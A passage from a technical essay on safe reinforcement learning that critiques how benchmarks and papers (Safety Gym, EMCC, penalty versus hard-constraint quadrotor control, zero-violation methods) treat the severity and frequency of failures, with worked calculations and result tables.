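A developer who uses a single failure label may be assuming that all failures are equally bad, which is false for a robot that can both drop boxes and hit people. Alternatively, the developer may be assuming that they have defined failure so narrowly that any remaining differences in severity do not matter. This second assumption may hold for some tasks but not others.

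The narrower claim can be made precise. Let h_min be the harm done by the mildest failure and h_max the harm done by the worst. A policy with failure probability p has an expected harm between h_min·p and h_max·p, if each episode contains at most one failure. Policy 1 is therefore certain to be less harmful than policy 2 if

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}>\frac{h_{\max}}{h_{\min}}$$

A method that cuts the failure rate by 50% is guaranteed not to increase harm only if the worst failure is at most twice as bad as the mildest. If the range is wider, harm may still fall, but the failure rate alone is not enough to tell. For the arm that carries boxes, the worst failure is hundreds or thousands of times as bad as the mildest, so halving the number of failures is little evidence that harm has fallen.

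Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tasks fit the narrower assumption fairly well. Each has a single kind of failure, and a small block that topples on a table does much the same damage every time. The fit is less clear for the walking robot, because the reward encourages speed and a fall at full speed could easily be more than twice as bad as a stumble from standing. The paper uses the word "catastrophic" both for a fall and for a block that slides over a line, so the word doesn't establish how bad a fall is.

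The trap tasks explicitly narrow what counts as failure. The agent starts each episode with a health counter of 25, which drops by 1 for every step it spends in a trap, and it fails only when the counter reaches zero. Brief mistakes don't count as failures, but an agent that leaves a trap after 24 steps gets the same label as one that never entered.

Narrowing the box-carrying arm's failure label to strikes alone would have more serious drawbacks. The critic would rank the two routes correctly, but dropped boxes would have to be accounted for elsewhere, such as in the reward. Strikes are also much rarer than drops, and a critic needs examples of failures to learn to predict them. Nobody wants a robot to practise the failures that most need their own label, so a developer would have to rely on simulation or recorded accidents.

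### Harm compared with another action

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm by comparison instead of by a list of unsafe states. An action harms someone if it leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have. In the paper's example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the rate of harm from a half to a quarter.

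For a patient in state x, the harm rate of action a relative to reference action a′ is

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big)$$

where Y(a) is the outcome under action a, and higher is better. The agent maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate, so β sets how much outcome it should give up to avoid harm.

The harm rate does not measure how much worse the outcome is. Suppose a treatment improves the average outcome by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 in the difference between treatments. If the differences are normally distributed, it harms 16% of patients. A treatment that improves the average by 10 points with a standard deviation of 10 also harms 16%, but by ten times as much. For a robot whose reference action is to stop, a dropped box and a struck person would each count once if stopping would have prevented them. The objective also includes the outcome itself,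 which does reflect severity, but there small gains to other patients can offset a large loss to one, which is the problem the penalty is meant to address. The paper also defines a "harm value", the average size of the loss, and its supplementary material shows how to use this as the penalty instead, but the experiments penalise only the rate.

Both measures require an assumption that no dataset can test, because a patient cannot receive both treatments at once. Li, Wu and Shi assume a correlation ρ between the outcomes the same patient would have under each treatment. If one treatment is better by 1 point on average and each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the harm rate is 24% when ρ = 0, 16% when ρ = 0.5 and zero when ρ = 1. They recommend trying several values of ρ.

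In a simple simulation with 1,000 individuals and 20 steps, they penalised the harm rate but reported the average size of the harm. The results for different penalties were:

| Penalty weight β | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

A small penalty reduced average harm by 44% and the outcome by only 2%. At β = 0.5, the loss of outcome was 26% by these supplementary figures, though the main text describes it as slight. Raising β to 0.9 reduced the outcome by another 43% without reducing average harm further. The measure of harm is also doubtful because its formula, as printed, counts every step at which treatment would have done worse than the reference, whether or not the policy chose treatment.

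They then applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 7 and ρ = 0, the outcome fell by 16% to 5.095 and the harm rate fell to 6.5%. They report a harm rate of 26.8% for the unpenalised policy at all three values of ρ, although the formula depends on ρ, so the comparisons at other values are hard to interpret. The results include only the rate of harm, so a doctor could not tell whether the remaining 6.5% involved slightly less effective treatment or a serious loss of immune function.

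## Safety Gym and the practice of counting every violation as one

Results in safe reinforcement learning are hard to compare when each research group chooses its own robots, tasks and definition of failure. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a shared set of simulated test problems, to make comparison easier. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained Markov decision process as the field's standard in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and built every problem to fit it. In the default settings, every unsafe step is assigned a cost of 1, whether the robot has crossed a boundary or run into a moving object.

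Each problem places a simulated robot in a cluttered space. The robot is a small car, a four-legged machine called Doggo or a point that slides over a flat surface. It has to reach a series of goals, press a series of highlighted buttons or push a box to a series of places. It should also avoid up to five kinds of danger. "Hazards" are marked circles on the floor, "vases" are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, and "pillars" are fixed obstacles. In the button task, the robot should also avoid the wrong buttons and "gremlins", which are moving objects. The layout changes at random before every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

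Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and lets researchers check that an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 has some dangers and Level 2 has many, and together these two levels provide 18 problems for testing safety.

### One point per unsafe step

At every step, the software reports a separate cost for each kind of danger and a combined cost. By default, each separate cost is an indicator, meaning it is 1 if the robot does the unsafe thing and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues also made the combined cost an indicator in their experiments. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so the robot may do something unsafe in an average of 2.5% of steps.

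In the button task, a robot gets a cost of 1 whether it drives over a marked circle, presses a wrong button or collides with a gremlin. The cost is the same for a gentle touch as for a collision at full speed, and it is still 1 if the robot hits the gremlin while in the circle.

Safety Gym's designers judged severity when they decided which interactions to count. The level 1 goal problems contain a vase that the robot can knock over without incurring a cost. In level 2, touching a vase incurs a cost of 1, the same as any other unsafe interaction.

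Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms with three random seeds on each of the 18 problems. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore violations. The "adjustable price" versions penalise violations using a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. All results in the table are scaled so that PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
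| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with an adjustable price | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with an adjustable price | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The two algorithms with an adjustable penalty removed almost all of the excess cost, but they also lost two-thirds or more of the return. With the four-legged robot, they earned almost no return. Constrained policy optimisation kept more of the return but exceeded the cost limit on nearly every problem.

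These figures don't show which accidents the algorithms learned to avoid. An algorithm could cut its cost by staying out of marked circles while still hitting gremlins, or the other way round. The ranking rule also ignores the type of accident. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the budget below any agent that meets it, so an agent that averages 26 steps of touching vases ranks below one that averages 25 steps of colliding with gremlins.

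### Equal severity is a default setting

A constrained Markov decision process accepts any cost, so the equal severity comes from the benchmark's design. If a designer gave a gremlin collision a weight of 50 and everything else a weight of 1, a robot that hit a gremlin for one step in half of its episodes would use up the whole budget of 25. The training algorithms would run unchanged, because their only cost input is a number at each step, and Safety Gym already reports the five kinds of violation separately. A designer could also give each kind its own budget. Ray and colleagues point out that users can configure the costs, and they let users choose the budget.

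Wachi and colleagues' survey distinguishes seven formulations of safe reinforcement learning, which help show how far the field's formulations can account for severity. The last column of the table below follows from the survey's definitions, some of which use a cost between 0 and 1 while others use only a set of unsafe states.

| What the constraint limits | How strictly | Can the cost be graded? |
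|---|---|---|
| Total cost of an episode | On average | Yes |
| Number of visits to unsafe states | On average | No |
| Any visit to an unsafe state | With a given probability | No |
| Cost of each step | On average | Yes |
| Total cost of an episode | Always | Yes |
| Cost of each step, with a fixed limit | Always | Yes |
| Cost of each step, with a limit that changes over time | Always | Yes |

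In the last three rows, a graded cost affects only which episodes or steps are over the limit.

The first formulation is the most common, with 22 of the 46 entries in Wachi and colleagues' list of representative work. It allows graded costs, but a paper can use it and still count every failure as one. In one of the 22, Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a safety critic on a yes-or-no failure label.

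Northeastern University's *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* says that many researchers choose the indicator because it is difficult to quantify how risky a decision is. Safety Gym's vases and gremlins are also only loosely based on real hazards, so any severity weights would be invented. Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget can express this, whereas a penalty in the reward keeps pushing the agent to lower the cost.

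Their defence of adding up costs is weaker. They write that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". This is true if every unsafe step does the same expected harm, regardless of its kind or what happened before it.

### Twenty-five steps in every episode, or a thousand in a few

The budget also ignores how the unsafe steps are spread over episodes. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode, and let Z be 1 if there is at least one and 0 if there are none. N is a whole number, so Z can never be larger than N. Taking the average of both gives the inequality from the first section:

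$$\Pr(N\ge1)=\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\mathbb{E}[N]$$

Wachi and colleagues reach the same result another way. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps.

An exact relation explains how loose the bound can be:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\Pr(N\ge1)\times\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge1]$$

The last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any. In Safety Gym it lies between 1 and 1,000. An expected cost of 25 is therefore compatible with any failure probability from 2.5% to 100%. Two invented policies sit at the ends of that range:

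| | Steady policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 2.5% |
| Unsafe steps in those episodes | 25 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |

Both policies exactly meet the budget, so an algorithm that considers only expected cost rates them as equally safe. Which is worse depends on how the harm builds up. If each unsafe step does the same damage, like exposure to a mild toxin, they are equally harmful. If the first contact does all the damage, as when a robot breaks a vase, the steady policy is 40 times as harmful because it breaks something in every episode. If damage grows with the square of the time spent in danger, as it might for an overheating motor, the concentrated policy is 40 times as harmful, averaging 0.025 × 1,000² = 25,000 per episode compared with 25² = 625 for the steady one.

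The concentrated policy is also harder to detect. Ray and colleagues trained the point and car robots on batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. A batch from the concentrated policy has a 47% chance of containing no unsafe steps and therefore a measured cost of zero. An algorithm that controls frequent small costs well in Safety Gym might do much worse with rare large ones.

A designer who wanted the budget to guarantee a failure probability of at most 5% would have to set it at 0.05, which is 500 times stricter than 25. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a total budget generally unsuitable for safety-critical applications because it can allow violations in every episode. Limiting the failure probability directly is difficult, however, because the algorithm has to evaluate each episode as a whole and its estimates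 of how to improve are noisy.

Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that uses overlapping windows of consecutive steps. A window is unsafe if it contains any unsafe step, and the expected number of unsafe windows must stay below a small number δ. This expected number is the ordinary count of unsafe steps when each window is one step long, and the failure probability when a single window covers the whole episode. For any length in between, meeting the limit still guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. Longer windows bring the constraint closer to the failure probability but make learning noisier. In tests with two simulated robots and three tasks, they report that intermediate windows balanced return and safety better than either extreme.

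Window length also changes how much a long violation counts compared with several short ones. With windows of ten steps, an isolated unsafe step away from the ends of the episode makes ten windows unsafe. Ten such steps, scattered widely, make 100 windows unsafe, but ten in a row make only 19 unsafe. The compromise therefore gives less weight to prolonged violations than to scattered ones, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid any violation at all, but researchers who care about long violations need a different measure.

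### Four things called severity

Several papers criticise indicator costs for ignoring severity, but between them they use the word in at least four senses.

| Meaning | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A robot crosses a forbidden area in 2 steps | It stays there for 40 steps |
| Depth of breach | A car exceeds the speed limit by 3 km/h | It exceeds the limit by 30 km/h |
| Closeness to danger | A robot passes a metre from a person | It passes at 5 centimetres |
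| Harm done | A person has a bruise | A person has a broken leg |

Only the last measures consequences, which is what severity means in the two-part definition of risk. The others can help predict harm but can also mislead. A robot arm may strike someone for a single step and break a bone, while a cleaning robot may sit for an hour on a carpet it should have avoided and harm nobody.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that one long violation is more harmful than a few occasional ones. Its measure, EMCC, divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these values over a third of the training. A stricter version averages only the worst batches, such as the worst 10%. On this version, with batches of ten episodes,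 the concentrated policy above would score 1, and the steady policy would score at most 0.025, even if its 25 unsafe steps were all in a row.

Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on their own task, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle that it should not enter. Each episode lasts up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, constrained policy optimisation and a more cautious algorithm called WCSAC both had unsafe steps 11% of the time during training. But in the last third of training, their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50, which correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps. Eckel and colleagues conclude that constrained policy optimisation explored more safely. This is more convincing because its value came from the worst of ten episodes at a time, which would tend to make it higher, while WCSAC's came from single episodes.

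The ranking is reversed for the trained policies. Constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 8.28, well over the limit, while WCSAC's was 0.01, so someone choosing a policy to deploy would prefer WCSAC. EMCC measures only how the agent behaved while it was learning.

A policy can also have a low EMCC if it breaks the rule in every episode but only briefly. The version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty learned to go straight through the forbidden area, at a cost of about 9 per episode. It had the lowest EMCC late in training on three of the four levels, because 9 steps out of 50 is a short run. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC alongside the average cost.

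Another comparison is less reliable. On a circle task from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, one algorithm was unsafe for 33% of steps and another for 17%. Late in training, the first had an EMCC of 0.21 and the second 0.58, so the second was safer by share of unsafe steps but less safe by EMCC. But the second algorithm's EMCC came from the worst of 20 episodes in each batch, and the first's came from a single episode, so some of the difference may be due to batch size. All the results are averages over only three training runs.

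The Northeastern University paper tries to reduce the number of failures an agent needs to learn from. It uses knowledge of the task to measure the risk near an unsafe state, so the agent can get a warning before it makes a serious mistake. For the warehouse robot, a designer might assign a cost of 0.2 at half a metre from a person and 0.8 at ten centimetres. The robot could then learn to keep its distance without hitting anybody.

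This approach doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, though. If the cost depends only on distance, being ten centimetres from a shelf has the same cost as being ten centimetres from a person. The designer still has to decide which is worse.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) questions the idea of a budget. A budget makes sense for fuel or total exposure, which an agent gradually uses up. It makes less sense for a simulated walker whose feet strike the ground with a force of more than 1.3 times its body weight. A strike that hard is a sign that the walker's gait is deteriorating, and an earlier gentle step doesn't make up for it.

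In their method, a violation of size c multiplies the weight of the current reward and all later ones by

$$\alpha=e^{-\lambda c}$$

where λ controls how strict the method is. With λ = 0.2, the final value for their simulated walkers, a violation of size 1 reduces the weight to 82%, and one of size 5 reduces it to 37%. The size c can be any number from zero upwards, so a designer can make it grow with the depth of the breach.

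To compare this method with a budget, Milosevic and colleagues introduce the "violation-depth profile". Despite the name, it measures how much cost the agent has accumulated so far, and not how far it has exceeded a limit at one step. With indicator costs it is simply a count of unsafe steps. Leaving aside their discounting, the profile gives the probability that the accumulated cost G is at least b, for every value of b. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve again, with accumulated cost in place of damage. The area under the curve is the average cost, while the new method depends on a different summary, which they call survival:

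$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\int_0^\infty\Pr(G\ge b)\,db\qquad\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big]$$

The two policies from the previous section show how different these summaries can be. At the end of an episode, the steady policy's curve stays at 1 up to 25, then drops to zero. The concentrated policy's curve is only 0.025 high but extends to 1,000. The area under each curve is 25. With λ = 0.2, survival is 0.7% for the steady policy and 97.5% for the concentrated one. The method would therefore rank the concentrated policy much higher, because after a few dozen unsafe steps, further ones make almost no difference. Failure probability shares this feature, whereas EMCC ranks the steady policy higher here.

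If the curve starts at 1 and falls exponentially, the two summaries agree, and keeping the average cost below a limit is equivalent to keeping survival above a corresponding level. Milosevic and colleagues used this to predict on which of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks their method would work with the familiar limit of 25. They calculated the curves from agents trained without a constraint. The curve for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, fitted the pattern approximately. The curve for the car's button task had nearly the right shape but started at the wrong height. On that task, one version of the method, with λ held fixed, either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. The result for the point robot's goal task was less clear. Neither version met the limit after a million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 and a spread of 11.4.

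The profile is useful because it keeps information that the average discards, but it shows harm only if the cost measures harm. If the cost is an indicator, a violation involving a vase and one involving a gremlin still count as one each on the horizontal axis.

### Severity in 72 papers

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a literature mapping by Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), gives some idea of the harms that safe reinforcement learning has studied. The team found 418 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022 and selected 72. From these they extracted 178 "risk factors", meaning groups of related bad outcomes such as falling into a hole or losing money on a share, and rated each by its worst possible outcome.

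| Severity | Worst outcome | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | The problem is theoretical and represents no real situation | 67 |
| Low | A minor inconvenience, such as bumping into someone | 29 |
| Medium | Temporary damage, such as a bruise | 45 |
| High | Permanent damage, such as a serious injury | 15 |
| Fatal | Death or complete destruction | 22 |

More than a third of the risk factors had no real-world severity, often because the experiment was a grid world or a video game. Another 37, about a fifth, had high or fatal severity and came mostly from applications such as robotics, driverless cars and medical treatment.

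The counts describe the dangers in the experiments, not how the algorithms dealt with them. A driverless car crash is a fatal risk factor even if the designer gave it a cost of 1. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues class severity as an "external" attribute because it depends on what the states, actions and rewards represent in the real world, and nobody can work it out from those alone.

Rating by the worst case also doesn't show how likely that case is. Most car crashes kill no one, but a crash in which someone could die is rated fatal. The definition of "fatal" also covers the destruction of the agent's own vehicle, as well as human deaths. Only 10 of the 178 factors mainly affected other people, robots or agents, while 148 mainly affected the agent itself, so at least 12 of the 22 fatal factors must have mainly affected the agent or its surroundings.

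The frequency figures are even easier to misread. They give the probability of a bad outcome once the agent is in a relevant state and has taken a relevant action, not how often trained policies cause serious accidents. If driving off a cliff always destroys the robot, the frequency is "guaranteed", even if a trained robot does it once in a million episodes. Of the 178 risk factors in the mapping, 112 are guaranteed, and another 35 have no frequency because the papers gave too little information or the problem was too complex. None is in the "very rare" category, for probabilities below 1%, but this doesn't show that the field has ignored rare disasters.

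Whether a paper includes both mild and serious failures is more relevant to the question of equal costs. According to the mapping's lists of papers at each severity level, 11 of the 17 papers with a fatal risk factor also have at least one of low, medium or high severity. Some of these factors may belong to separate experiments within a paper. If they belong to the same experiment, a cost of 1 for each would treat a death the same as a less severe failure, but the mapping doesn't record what costs the researchers assigned.

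## Penalties and hard constraints in quadrotor control

A budget of 25 unsafe steps and a 3% limit on the probability of failure both permit some failures. A designer who wants none can subtract a large penalty from the reward for each failure, or impose a hard constraint, which blocks any action that could lead to one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

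The drone has to fly a vertical loop while flipping through 360°. The loop has a radius of 1.5 metres and is centred 2 metres above the ground, so it reaches 3.5 metres, but there is a ceiling at 3 metres. The prescribed path is above the ceiling for about 28 of the 106 steps, so the drone cannot follow all of it without failing. At each step the agent loses reward for errors in position, velocity and orientation. Yun and colleagues tuned this reward for flying the loop, without regard to the ceiling.

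### Keeping an escape route open

The method starts from a small region around a steady hover at 2 metres. A standard controller provably keeps the drone in this region, which extends no higher than 2.49 metres. A second controller, the backup policy, learns to bring the drone into the region from outside it. It scores 0.99^N if it arrives after N steps without crossing the ceiling, and 0 if it crosses first or never arrives, so it learns to return quickly.

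A state has an escape route if the backup policy could fly from there to the hovering region within two seconds while staying below the ceiling. Before each action, the software simulates those two seconds and calculates how the main policy's proposed action would change the outcome. If h is the clearance below the ceiling that the backup flight would have at a given future moment, the action must satisfy

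$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-4h$$

If the backup flight would pass 10 centimetres below the ceiling, the action may reduce that clearance by at most 40 centimetres per second, or 0.8 centimetres in one step. A similar rule keeps the end of the backup flight inside the hovering region. When a proposed action breaks a rule, the software replaces it with the nearest action that follows the rules.

The safety proof begins with the backup policy, whose action satisfies the rules in any state with an escape route, so at least one action is always permitted there. Every permitted action leads to another state with an escape route, and all such states are below the ceiling. A drone that starts with an escape route therefore always has one. Control engineers call this property forward invariance, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses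 it to define safety.

The main policy trains with this correction switched on, but it doesn't learn to avoid the ceiling without it. When Yun and colleagues switched the correction off after training, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test flights. No flight crossed when they added the correction to a policy trained without it, but training with the correction cut tracking errors by 41–45% compared with adding it afterwards.

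The proof assumes an exact model of how the drone responds to each command, no random disturbances, and a starting state from which the drone can avoid failure. It also assumes a control rate high enough that checking safety at each step covers the time between steps. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on a real drone, where a gust or a worn motor could break these assumptions. The chance of hitting a real ceiling would then depend on the model's error, which the proof does not estimate. The guarantee also covers only the failures that the designer listed. This task has no constraint for the ground, so a flight that ended below floor level would still count as safe.

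### A penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1,000

Two of the comparison agents had no such correction. One lost 1 point for each step above the ceiling, and the other lost 1,000. Two more agents had a cost limit of zero, one enforcing it with an adjustable penalty and the other with constrained policy optimisation. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 flights. They report tracking errors instead of returns, but the return falls as these errors grow.

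| Method | Typical position error | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Worst overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 per unsafe step | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| Adjustable price | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
| Hard constraint, hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 100% | 0 |
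| Hard constraint, learned backup | 0.59 m | 100% | 0 |

The smaller penalty was too low for this reward. It subtracted 1 point per step, the same as a velocity error of half a metre per second, so the agent had little reason to treat crossing the ceiling as worse than an ordinary velocity error. Following the loop through the ceiling incurred about 28 points in penalties, compared with 28,000 under the larger penalty.

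With the penalty of 1,000, about 10 of the 10,000 flights crossed the ceiling, and none by more than 4 millimetres. A crossing that small lowers the safe-flight rate as much as an overshoot of 2.41 metres. The larger penalty did almost as well as the hard constraint when measured by how far flights went over the ceiling.

The methods differed more clearly in tracking, where the hard constraint with a learned backup had about half the position error. It had the advantage of an exact model of the drone, whereas the penalised agents learned by trial and error. It also depended on a good backup policy. From test states near the ceiling, the learned backup reached the hovering region safely 69% of the time, and the hand-designed one 36%. With the hand-designed backup, the position error was no better than with the penalty of 1,000, although velocity and orientation errors were lower.

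The result was similar in a second task, where a simulated vehicle had to follow a path that left its lane. With the penalty of 1, only 1.8% of episodes were safe. With the penalty of 1,000, all of them were safe, but the typical sideways error was 1.11 metres, compared with 0.53 metres for the hard constraint.

### How large a penalty must be

A short calculation shows when a penalty is large enough. Suppose a safe policy never fails and earns an expected return of J. An unsafe policy earns at most G more before penalties, and fails with a probability of at least η. If the designer subtracts λ for each failure, the unsafe policy's expected total is at most

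$$J+G-\lambda\eta$$

This is less than J whenever

$$\lambda>\frac{G}{\eta}$$

With G = 1 and η = 0.001, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to guarantee that the safe policy scores higher. If failures occur once in a million episodes, it must exceed 1,000,000. The required penalty grows without limit as failures become rarer, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every case.

The bound also holds when the designer applies the penalty at every unsafe step, because an episode with a failure has at least one such step. Discounting raises the bound: with a discount factor of 0.99, it is about three times as high for a failure at the end of the 106-step flight.

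This may help to explain the last few failures in the quadrotor experiment. With a penalty of 1,000, an agent that takes one unsafe step in every thousand flights loses an average of 1 point per flight. It would lose as much by flying half a metre per second off its target speed for a single step. Imperfect training could also explain failures this rare.

A penalty that never eliminates risk may still make it very small. Suppose that flying closer to the ceiling raises the return by √η and adds a failure probability of η. The ratio of gain to probability is 1/√η, which grows without limit as η approaches zero, so some risk is worth taking under any finite penalty λ. But the agent's best choice is η = 1/(4λ²), which for a penalty of 1,000 is one failure in four million flights.

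The bound does not measure harm. If a broken propeller counts as 50 units of harm, a penalty of 50 lets the agent accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking one for a gain of 1. The expected harm is 0.05, so an engineer who weighs likelihood by severity would also accept that risk. A penalty above 1,000 would stop the agent from taking it, but would overstate the harm more than 20 times. A designer therefore has to decide whether the penalty should measure severity or prevent failures altogether, because the two aims can require very different numbers.

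### Why very large penalties disturb learning

An agent estimates the average penalty from a limited number of episodes. If the failure probability is 0.001 and the penalty is 1,000, the average is 1, but on average the agent receives no penalty in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and the full penalty in one. The standard deviation is about 32. If the designer sets the penalty at G/η, the standard deviation is roughly G/√η, so the signal becomes noisier as failures become rarer, even though its average stays the same.

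A batch of 30 episodes has a 97% chance of no failures. In that case, the unsafe policy looks 1 point better than the safe one, and training pushes the agent towards it. In the other 3% of batches, the unsafe policy looks at least 32 points worse, and training pushes the agent away from it far too hard. The agent would need about 100,000 episodes to estimate the average penalty with a standard error of 10% of its value.

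Large penalties can also disrupt the training of neural networks. When a network learns by reducing squared errors, an error of 1,000 changes it a thousand times as strongly as an error of 1, so a single failure can spoil its estimates for ordinary flying. Developers often cap the size of each update to prevent this, as Yun and colleagues did, but the cap also stops the penalty from having its full effect.

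The quadrotor results show no clear sign of instability with a penalty of 1,000. The position error varied less between training runs than with a penalty of 1 (a standard deviation of 0.33 metres versus 0.45). However, the penalised agents began with a policy already trained to follow the loop, so they had plenty of ceiling crossings to learn from. The test would be much harder with a failure that occurs once in a million flights.

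### How often learned policies reach zero violations

A cost limit of zero is also a hard constraint in theory. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that limits above zero suit soft constraints, such as battery use or wear, where some cost is acceptable. For collisions near people, they want policies that avoid violations entirely. They tested their algorithm and ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting the cost limit to zero for the other ten.

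The algorithm changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it calculates the largest cost reduction available, requires 75% of it, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest return.

The best methods avoided violations in 99% of episodes when a car had to drive in a circle, and in all episodes when a one-legged robot had to obey a speed limit. The four tasks with the most obstacles were harder. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation.

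| Task | Safest method | Wagner and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding point robot pushes a box | 84% | 79% |
| Car pushes a box | 93% | 71% |
| Sliding point robot reaches goals | 88% | 68% |
| Car reaches goals | 89% | 66% |

On all four, the safest method had a negative average return, while the new method's was positive. Policies trained to avoid all violations still had one in at least 7–16% of episodes, and in 21–34% if they also earned a positive average return.

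Part of the difficulty is specific to the adjustable penalty weight. An average cost can never fall below zero, so with a limit of zero the weight can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues found that a low weight permits unsafe behaviour and a high one makes the agent too cautious. Their own method has a similar setting, the required share of the possible cost reduction. Raising it made the policies safer but less rewarding, although in theory any share below 100% leads to the same final result.

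The phrase "zero constraint violation" can also have a weaker meaning, that the expected cost stays within a limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees this with high probability for every policy its algorithm uses while learning, provided the algorithm starts with one policy known to be strictly safe. If the limit is 0.05 failures per episode, a policy that fails in one episode out of 20 has zero constraint violation.

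### Failures that no reward can offset

A hard constraint often rests on a moral claim that no amount of reward can make up for certain failures. Under this claim, the policy with the lower failure probability is always better, and return matters only if the probabilities are equal. Philosophers and economists call this kind of ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. Wagner and colleagues' theorem describes a lexicographic ranking that compares average cost first.

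A lexicographic ranking violates continuity, one of the axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based expected utility theory in the 1940s. Suppose that flying the loop safely is better than staying on the ground, which is better than hitting a person. Continuity requires that attempting the loop be better than staying on the ground if the chance of hitting a person is small enough. Under the lexicographic ranking, staying on the ground is better however small that chance is.

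No finite utility can reproduce that refusal. Give the safe loop a value of 1, staying on the ground 0 and hitting a person −L. With a probability p of hitting a person, the attempt has a positive expected value whenever

$$p<\frac{1}{1+L}$$

A larger L makes this threshold smaller but never zero, just as a larger penalty deters rarer failures but not all of them.

Everyday behaviour counts against the strict ranking. People drive to a shop for a slightly better loaf of bread, although the trip adds a small risk of killing someone. The moral objection to pricing lives, which Geibel and Wysotzki raised, is more persuasive when the death is certain than when its probability is one in a billion. A hard constraint also has a practical defence, because a drone may badly underestimate a small probability, and that mistake is less likely to cause harm under a rule that ignores expected gains.

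The rule runs into trouble when every action carries some risk. Imagine that a drone loses a motor over a town and has to come down in one of two places, with these invented probabilities:

| | Car park | Playing field |
|---|---|---|
| Damages a parked car | 2% | 0% |
| Injures a person | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Any failure | 2.01% | 0.1% |

When a quadrotor's only two options lead to failure, a zero-failure rule forbids both and cannot choose between them. Kushwaha and Biron list a version of this problem among the open questions for hard constraints, asking whether a safety filter can always find a permitted action. Yun and colleagues' method avoids this problem only while the drone has an escape route.

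A controller that minimizes the probability of failure would repeat the mistake from the box-carrying arm example and send the drone to the playing field, where it is ten times as likely to injure someone.

Putting failure probability first causes another problem, even in normal flight. Return matters only when policies are equally risky, so if every policy has a slightly different risk, return never affects the choice. The drone would stay on the ground to reduce a risk of one in a billion to one in two billion. A designer could ignore risks below one in a million per flight, but that is a chance constraint, and someone has to justify the threshold.

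A defender of hard constraints can reply that the designer should rank them, so that a drone that cannot satisfy them all gives up the lowest-ranked one first. The drone must first avoid people, then cars, then the ceiling, and only then consider its task. This approach needs a ranking of severity but no exact weights. It gives a clear answer when outcomes are certain, so a drone that must hit either a car or a person hits the car.

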